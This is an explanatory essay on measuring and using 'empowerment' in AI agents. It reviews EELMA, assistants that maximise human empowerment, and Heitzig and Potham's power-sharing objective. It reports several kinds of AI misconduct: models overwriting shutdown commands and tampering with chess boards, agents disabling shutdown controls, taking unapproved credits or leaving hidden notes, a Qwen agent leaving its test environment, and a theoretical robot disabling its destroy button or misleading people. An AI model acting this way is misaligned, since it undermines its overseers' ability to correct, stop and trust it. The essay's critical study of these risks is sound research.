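Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured the influence that language models have when they act as agents, for example by browsing the web. They wanted a way to assess an agent's general ability without writing a test for every task. What they measure is not channel capacity, because it has no maximum over ways of acting. It is the mutual information between the actions that the agent actually takes and a later state:

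$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{P(s_*\mid s,a)}{P(s_*\mid s)}\right]$$

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is the agent's action, and *s*\* is the state a random number of steps later. The score is high when knowing the action makes it much easier to predict where the agent will end up. Song and colleagues call this score effective empowerment, and it is a form of exercised empowerment.

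Their estimator, EELMA, works from transcripts of what the agent saw and did:

1. A language model turns each description of a state or action into a list of numbers, and a small network compresses the list.
2. Two further networks learn to pick out the future state that really followed from a batch of futures taken from other transcripts. They do this once with only the current state to go on, and once with the action as well.
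3. The estimator subtracts the first score from the second, which shows how much the action helped.
4. The average of these differences is the estimate of effective empowerment.

The researchers first tried EELMA on two text games small enough to check its estimates by counting. In one, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid containing boxes. It scored lowest when immovable boxes trapped it in two squares, higher when it had a way out, and highest when it could move the boxes. The other game was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving four discs between three rods. Scores there were higher when the discs were spread out and more moves were possible. EELMA's typical error was 0.056 bits on the grid and 0.158 bits in the puzzle.

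They also had a language model reword the descriptions, so the same state could appear in many forms. Counting then failed because it treated each wording as a new state. The main results give EELMA a typical error of 0.127 bits on the reworded puzzle, but an appendix gives an average estimate of 0.025 bits when the true figure was 0.295. These two results are hard to reconcile.

Effective empowerment generally rose and fell with success in these games. When the researchers stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before each move, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. It also fell further below the theoretical maximum as they added boxes or discs. This makes sense because the agents had many different goals, and a competent agent takes different actions for each goal and so ends up in different places.

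Song and colleagues also support the connection with a theorem relating effective empowerment to average reward over random goals. The proof assumes that where the agent starts and what it does first make no difference in the long run. That is false in the four rooms, where the outcome depends entirely on the first press, and for permanent choices in general.

### How well did the score track success on real tasks?

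The researchers then used WebArena, a set of working copies of websites on which agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. They tested the models GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. On three of the four sites, the correlation between effective empowerment and discounted reward ranged from 0.83 to 0.94. On the shopping site there was no clear relationship, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

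The pooled results are much weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.39 across all 16 combinations of model and site. In a second test, where three sizes of Qwen model did customer-service tasks, the correlation was 0.71, but with only six data points. Neither correlation would be statistically significant by conventional standards. Simpler measures of the variety in an agent's behaviour mostly did worse, which is some evidence that the link between actions and results matters.

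Effective empowerment can also be a poor guide to how well an agent does its tasks. In the customer-service test, the smallest model invented invalid commands for the retail tasks and received many different error messages, which looked like influence. On the copy of Reddit, o3 completed 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o 14%, but o3 scored only 0.39 bits to GPT-4o's 0.71 because discounting penalised o3 for taking longer. Qwen left the copy for outside websites, often the real Reddit, in about 40% of its attempts, which raised its score even though it failed its tasks.

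Qwen left its test environment and gained access to more of the internet. The researchers explain that it often confused the copy with the real site, so this behavior may not show a motive to seek power.

### Which moments scored highest?

Song and colleagues then looked for moments when an agent gained a lot of influence at once. They changed the administration page of the online shop so that the agent had to find a username and password and log in before it could do its task. GPT-4o with a memory of one step logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. GPT-4o-mini never logged in, and GPT-4o without memory failed in all 20 of its attempts.

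Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, while typing invalid ones scored −0.094. True mutual information can't be negative, so the minus sign is an estimation error. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames. This is promising for monitoring, because the estimator was not given the information that logging in was important. A similar tool might detect other moments when an agent gains access to something, including ones that a safety team had not thought to look for.

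This does not show that GPT-4o wanted access. The agent had to log in to do what people had asked, and the instructions in the paper's appendix identify the page that lists the passwords. An agent that wanted control for its own sake could type the same password and get the same score. The correlation between empowerment and success doesn't show a desire for control either. A better agent has more effect on its surroundings because it is better at its task, just as a good driver has more control over a car than a bad one. Song and colleagues also say that high empowerment does not necessarily mean that an agent is power-seeking.

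To learn about an agent's motives, a researcher has to vary the situation and see what changes the agent's choice. An agent that logs in only when its task requires it is using access as a means to complete the task. One that also logs in when it has nothing to gain might value access itself, or it might just be following a habit from training.

### Do language models pursue instrumental subgoals?

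Early experiments produced striking results that were hard to interpret. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one in which models worked through maths problems until they were instructed to shut down. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when the researchers had told them not to. In another experiment, agents playing chess against a very strong program occasionally altered the board in their favour, especially if they had been told they could not win normally.

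Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, point out several problems with tests like these. A model may realise it is being tested, or act out a role that the scenario suggests. Later analysis found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of the shutdown resistance. They also cite a study by Hopman and colleagues in which models rarely schemed in realistic situations, but the results depended heavily on prompts that encouraged the models to act independently.

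Their own experiment tested ten models on seven ordinary office tasks done on a computer. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. For instance, a model with too little money for cloud services could ask for more, or take credits from another team without approval. A model whose training run was about to end could save its work and request an extension, or disable the shutdown controls. Other shortcuts included using someone else's account and leaving hidden notes for future sessions.

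Each task had eight versions. In the standard version, the rules forbade the shortcut but the official procedure worked. The others changed one thing at a time, such as whether anyone was watching, how clear the rules were, how much was at stake, or whether the shortcut was allowed or useful. In one version, the official procedure could not finish the task. Each model tried every version three times, which gave 1,680 runs. A program checked what the model had done to the files and controls, so the main results did not depend on the reasons the model gave.

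Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found the shortcut behaviour in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models produced about two thirds of these cases, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 85%. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the standard version (33 more cases in 210 runs). Telling models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

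This supports a modest version of the claim about pursuit, that some current models will break a rule to gain resources or keep something running when they can't finish their task otherwise. It does not suggest that they generally want power, since they didn't do this in most runs where an honest route was available. In the shutdown tasks, the models kept a training job or virtual machine running because their work depended on it, so a wish to survive is not the obvious explanation.

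The experiment also provides little evidence about the catastrophic claim, because the tasks were short and the stakes were deliberately low. Some of the shortcuts were not standard examples of instrumental convergence, and two versions allowed the shortcut, so the overall rate includes cases where the models broke no rule. But the models' behaviour undermines the reassurance Thorstad takes from GPT-4o's answer, since a model can correctly state what it should do and still do something else when the approved way of reaching its goal fails.

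Motives would be just as hard to establish in a more serious case. Suppose agents broke into an outside company's systems during a test of their hacking abilities. They might be trying to learn how the test was scored or to steal the answers, or they might value the access itself. Their estimated effective empowerment might well rise at the moment of the break-in, as it did when GPT-4o typed the right password, but that rise would not show why they wanted access.

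## What happens when an AI is told to increase people's empowerment?

If control over the future is useful for most goals, a helper could serve someone by protecting their control, without knowing what they want. Suppose a robot has to carry a person from the foyer to either the closed cell or the hub, and the person cannot tell it where they want to end up. The robot should choose the hub, because the person can reach more places from there. A more common approach is for the helper to infer the person's goal from their behaviour, but Heitzig and Potham point out that people's goals change and that behaviour may not be enough to identify them.

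### Companions and the three laws

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016) applied the idea to companion characters in video games. Their method, coupled empowerment maximisation, combines the player's empowerment, the companion's empowerment and a "transfer" empowerment, which is a channel capacity between the two. The capacity from the companion's actions to the player's observations is high when the companion can affect what the player experiences, and the capacity in the other direction is high when the companion can respond to what the player does.

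*Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes replacing Isaac Asimov's fictional laws with three heuristics that don't depend on language. Asimov's laws require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. To follow them, a robot would have to understand words such as "harm". Under Salge and Polani's heuristics, the robot keeps the human's empowerment high, stays responsive to the human's actions, and keeps its own empowerment high so that it can go on working.

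A simple way to combine the three is a weighted sum:

$$E_{\text{total}}=w_1E_{\text{human}}+w_2E_{\text{transfer}}+w_3E_{\text{robot}}$$

With equal weights, a robot raises its total by taking a tool from a person if it gains 3 bits of empowerment, the person loses 2 and nothing else changes. Asimov's ranking would rule this out. But under a strict ranking, the robot would destroy itself to give the person an extra hundredth of a bit. Someone therefore has to decide how much weight to give the robot's own empowerment.

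### Measuring the influence a person uses

Later researchers mostly dropped the robot's own empowerment and looked for a version of human empowerment that could be computed in larger worlds. In *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), Du and colleagues added human empowerment to an assistant's ordinary reward. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that Du's team calculated a substitute, the variety of final states the human could reach. Variety is easy to estimate from random trials, but variety alone gives an assistant no reason to prefer the hub to the roulette room.

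*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) uses effective empowerment, which counts only the influence that the person actually exercises. Myers and colleagues estimated it by contrastive learning, training a network to estimate how much more likely a future becomes once the person's action is known. EELMA later used the same method for language-model agents.

In the slippery hub, for instance, suppose a person presses the buttons equally often. When they press button 3, they are 2.8 times as likely as usual to end in room 3, which scores 1.49 bits, and 0.4 times as likely to end in each of the other rooms, which scores −1.32 bits. The first outcome occurs 70% of the time, so the average score is 0.643 bits. The assistant can use these scores as a reward without listing every state or guessing the person's goal.

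Whether a high score means that the person gets what they want depends on several conditions. Heitzig and Potham's comparison of individual power with empowerment, whose proof they say resembles a derivation by Myers and colleagues, leads to a simple bound. If a fully rational person makes one choice, and each of *k* outcomes is equally likely to be their goal, then

$$\text{average chance of success}\ \ge\ \frac{2^{E}}{k}$$

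where *E* is empowerment. Effective empowerment is never larger than empowerment, so the bound also holds with effective empowerment in its place. It guarantees success in the hub, a 39% chance in the slippery hub (where the true figure is 70%) and 25% in the roulette room.

The bound no longer holds if the person misunderstands the buttons, as with the drinks machine whose wires were swapped. A different problem arises if the person has one fixed goal. Someone who always presses button 3 has an effective empowerment of zero, so a helper that maximised the score could disconnect all four buttons, including button 3, without lowering the score. The method therefore needs data from people with many different goals, even though it doesn't require identifying those goals.

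Effective empowerment handles the switchboard with blocked doors better than capacity does, because people who want to enter a room do not touch the switches, and so the switches add nothing to their effective empowerment. This is one way to avoid counting irrelevant influence, but it works only when the helper accurately models how people pursue their goals.

### An assistant that stops at decision points

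Programmers who use AI assistants often accept a long block of suggested code and then have to fix the part where the assistant guessed wrong. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to write the obvious code and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

Their method, Empower, starts from finished programs. It cuts a program at a random point and asks a language model how predictable the following text is. It then trains the assistant to write the longest continuation that is predictable enough:

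$$i^*=\max\left\{i:\ -\log_2\hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens}\mid \text{text so far})<\eta\right\}$$

A token is a word or part of one, π̂ is the language model's probability, and η is a threshold. With η = 0.32, the whole continuation must have a probability of at least 0.8. Suppose the model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.6. The first two together have a probability of 0.97, but adding the third lowers it to 0.58, so the assistant learns to stop after two. The model is not given the problem the program is meant to solve, so text counts as predictable only if it follows from the code so far.

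A person who types predictable text has little effective empowerment at that moment. Ellis and colleagues use the unpredictability of the next token as an upper bound on it. In their model, text is only ever added, so every token the person typed stays in the finished program and counts towards empowerment, much as a display of the last button pressed gave the closed cell 2 bits. An arbitrary variable name can therefore score as highly as the choice of an algorithm, even though it matters less.

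The researchers trained small assistants on attempted solutions to 4,138 competitive programming questions. Another language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, wrote the solutions, and the researchers did not filter out the wrong ones. In the first test, Gemma also played the programmer on 554 new problems. At each turn it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then added up to 10 tokens of its own.

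Empower increased the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over an assistant fine-tuned without the stopping rule. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the assistant, the success rate was more than double that of the strongest alternative. An untrained assistant limited to 10 tokens had its suggestions accepted about as often in some cases, but produced fewer correct programs. Empower also did best on a score that gives less credit for a correct program the more text the programmer had to read and write.

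Eighteen people then tried two assistants without knowing which was which. One was Empower with a much looser threshold, η = 4, and the other was the untrained model limited to 20 tokens.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
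| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference corresponds to 14 of 18 people. The reported *p*-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.03. Participants also tended to find Empower's suggestions more relevant, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The study is good evidence that people prefer an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner. It is weaker evidence that empowerment is the reason, because the other assistant made 60% more suggestions and its suggestions were nearly twice as long. A fairer comparison would have been with an assistant trained to be equally brief by some other rule. The researchers included such assistants in the simulation but not in the study with people. They also tested only competitive programming problems, where most of the important decisions concern a single short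 program.

### When helping one person harms another

An assistant that increases one person's control can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2026), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this on five-by-five grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal that moved when they reached it. The assistant could move the boxes that blocked their way.

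The researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's effective empowerment over three steps, and another to help the user reach their particular goal. Neither assistant's reward depended on what happened to the bystander. The bystander counted as disempowered if they had less effective empowerment over the episode than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered: empowerment assistant | Bystander disempowered: goal assistant |
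|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from outside the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each figure comes from 100 randomly generated layouts. In one, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, it built a narrow gap and stayed in it. In a third case, the assistant left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. An assistant acting at random would sometimes have freed the bystander by accident, so "disempowered" in this case means the assistant failed to help.

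More capable assistants did not always do more harm. The goal assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander might get in the user's way, but the empowerment assistant rarely had a reason to do so. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because its calculation assumed the bystander would move at random anyway. If so, the lower rate comes from a simplification in the calculation, and the empowerment assistant might freeze the bystander more often if it used a more accurate model of them.

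As a remedy, Yang and colleagues also tried having the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 110 other layouts, in which people had to collect a key first. The original empowerment assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also made the user significantly less successful and the bystander more successful. There is no neutral way to weight different people's empowerment, and the assistant would need to know what every bystander can do. A simple sum also lets one person lose all their empowerment if another gains enough.

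### Sharing power between people

Heitzig and Potham designed an objective that makes such trades harder. It begins with individual power, the measure of how probably a person would attain each of a family of goals, and combines it across people:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

*I*ₕ is the individual power of person *h*, and ξ sets how strongly the formula opposes inequality. Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of requirements. The formula must treat everyone alike, rise when a more powerful person gives some power to a less powerful one, and keep the same value when someone with unlimited power is added.

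With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, the total is the same but the score is −0.09. When everyone starts with 1 bit, taking away one person's last bit never raises the score if at most 2^ξ − 1 others benefit, however much they gain. With ξ = 1, this protects the person against gains for only one other. Protecting one person against gains for everyone else on Earth would require a ξ of about 33. Including another person with finite power also lowers the score, so the robot must not be able to influence who is counted. Adding a third person with 2 bits to the first example, for instance, would lower the score from 1 to 0.42.

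The robot then combines these scores over time and over uncertain futures:

$$D=\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma_r^{k}\,2^{-\eta P(s_{t+k})},\qquad L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\left[D^{\rho}\right]$$

Here *D* is the total disempowerment along one possible future, γᵣ is the robot's discount factor, η determines how much it tries to avoid periods of low power, and ρ determines how much it tries to avoid uncertainty. Every further moment adds to *D*, so a long future can score lower than a short one even if people have more power in it. With γᵣ = 0.99 and the other settings at 1, a person who keeps 2 bits forever gives a score of −4.64, while a world that ends at once with 0 bits scores 0. To avoid rewarding an early end, a designer has to keep counting the final state forever, as Heitzig and Potham do in their example about destroying the robot.

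The robot chooses its actions at random, favouring those with higher scores. If one action scores 1 bit higher than another, the robot is 2^β times as likely to choose it. This "soft" maximisation is meant to limit the damage if the robot's model is wrong or the formula leaves out something important about power. The drawback is that the robot sometimes chooses a much worse action. With β = 1 and only two actions available, it would choose one that scores 3 bits lower one time in nine.

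### Allowing for mistakes

Because individual power depends on how people would actually behave, the robot has reasons to make their choices easier. Suppose a person is *e*^β times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other option. (This β describes the person, not the robot.) Heitzig and Potham show that the best number of options is then

$$k\approx\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

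where ζ is the exponent that rewards reliability. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the robot would offer 19 options, which gives the person 2.40 bits of individual power. With 100 options they would have only 1.51 bits, although their empowerment would be 6.64. Even with 19 options, however, they would get the one they wanted only 53% of the time. A designer who considered that too unreliable would have to choose a higher ζ.

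The robot would also ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and slightly prefers quick results, acting immediately gives them a capability of 0.89 for each goal. Asking once before acting raises it to 0.96. Asking twice is slightly worse than asking once, because the person may also make a mistake when confirming. A robot that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to ask, since capacity is calculated as if people can choose their actions without error.

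Heitzig and Potham prove that, with one fully rational person, a robot that makes a binding promise about its behaviour does at least as well as one that doesn't, because the person can plan around the promise. They expect the robot to follow social norms for a similar reason. But the robot might mislead people about one another if false beliefs would help them attain more of their goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the difference between what people believe about others and what the robot predicts.

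### Would it let people switch it off?

The robot accepts correction only when it expects doing so to preserve people's power. Heitzig and Potham consider one person and a robot with a pause button and a destroy button. The person has *y* bits of power with the robot's help and *x* bits without it. Being able to use a button adds 1 bit. The robot can disable either button, and it expects the person to want it paused with probability *p* at any step.

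In most cases the robot disables the destroy button, because the person would lose its help permanently. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects the person to press the button too often or to lose too much during a pause. In a simulation where the robot's help was worth 10 bits, it kept the pause button working only if *p* was below about 1/11.

The robot would usually be less tolerant than this. In their appendix, Heitzig and Potham raise the number of bits to a power, whereas their objective raises 2 to a power that depends on the number of bits. With the objective as defined, the pause button stays enabled if

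$$\gamma_r\,p<\frac{2^{\xi\eta}-1}{2^{\xi\eta(y-x)}-1}$$

When ξη is very small, the right-hand side is close to 1/(*y* − *x*), which matches the simulation. When ξη = 1 and the robot's help is worth 10 bits, *p* must be below about 1 in 1,000. The settings that protect people most strongly against losing power therefore also make the robot less willing to be paused.

Nobody has yet tested any of this with a real system. Heitzig and Potham present their wider predictions as hypotheses and ask others to look for faults independently.

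### Who chooses the list of goals?

Individual power excludes the useless switches if none of the listed goals involves them. This is the other way to handle irrelevant influence, but the measure then depends on which goals are listed. Suppose someone replaces the goal "be in end room 4" with 16 goals that differ only in where a cup stands in that room. A person who can enter only end room 4 but can choose where to put the cup has 4 bits of individual power, while someone who can choose among the other three rooms has 1.58 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot could exploit the choice of goals in this way, and they defer a proposed fix to a companion manuscript.

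Heitzig and Potham suggest removing the choice of goals by counting every possible state as a goal, or every possible continuation of the present state if different routes can lead to the same state. Nobody can then favour a goal by describing it in more detail than the others. But for a person who makes no mistakes and does not mind delay, the working switchboard has 585 such goals over three steps, including the one already attained, while the working doors have 28. Individual power is then 9.19 bits with the switches and 4.81 with the doors, so the robot would block the doors again.

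The robot could weight each goal by how likely people are to have it. Heitzig and Potham describe this as a middle way between empowering people in general and assisting with one known goal. This weighting would reduce the value of the switches, but the robot would have to learn what people want, which empowerment was supposed to avoid. If the robot learned this incorrectly, or someone manipulated what it learned, that would again change whose options it protected.

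### Would the helper become powerful itself?

Ellis and colleagues recognise that training an assistant to empower itself would create a "general power-seeking agent", and say that their method avoids this risk because it is about collaboration with people. That seems right for an assistant that suggests a few words of code. But a more capable assistant could have an indirect reason to seek power, because more resources would usually help it achieve its goal of increasing people's control.

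Heitzig and Potham accept that this could happen. They expect their robot to protect its own existence. A robot that did research and shared its findings might also gain more power than the people it was helping, because only the robot could understand some of the results. They say it is debatable whether this is a problem if people's power is increasing too. But their formula counts only human power, so it would not measure a growing gap. People may find it harder to correct a robot that is far more powerful than they are, even if they have more options than before.

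Dependence on the robot is a related problem, because individual power includes everything that people can do with its help. Heitzig and Potham suggest telling the robot to assume that it may stop working. Suppose it can give someone either 2 bits of power that last only as long as it works, or 1 bit that does not depend on it. With the same settings as before, if the robot assumes that it will always work, the first option scores −4.64 and the second −5.64. If it assumes a 2% chance of permanent failure at each step, the first score falls to −6.23, below the second, so the robot prefers the option that makes the person less dependent on it.
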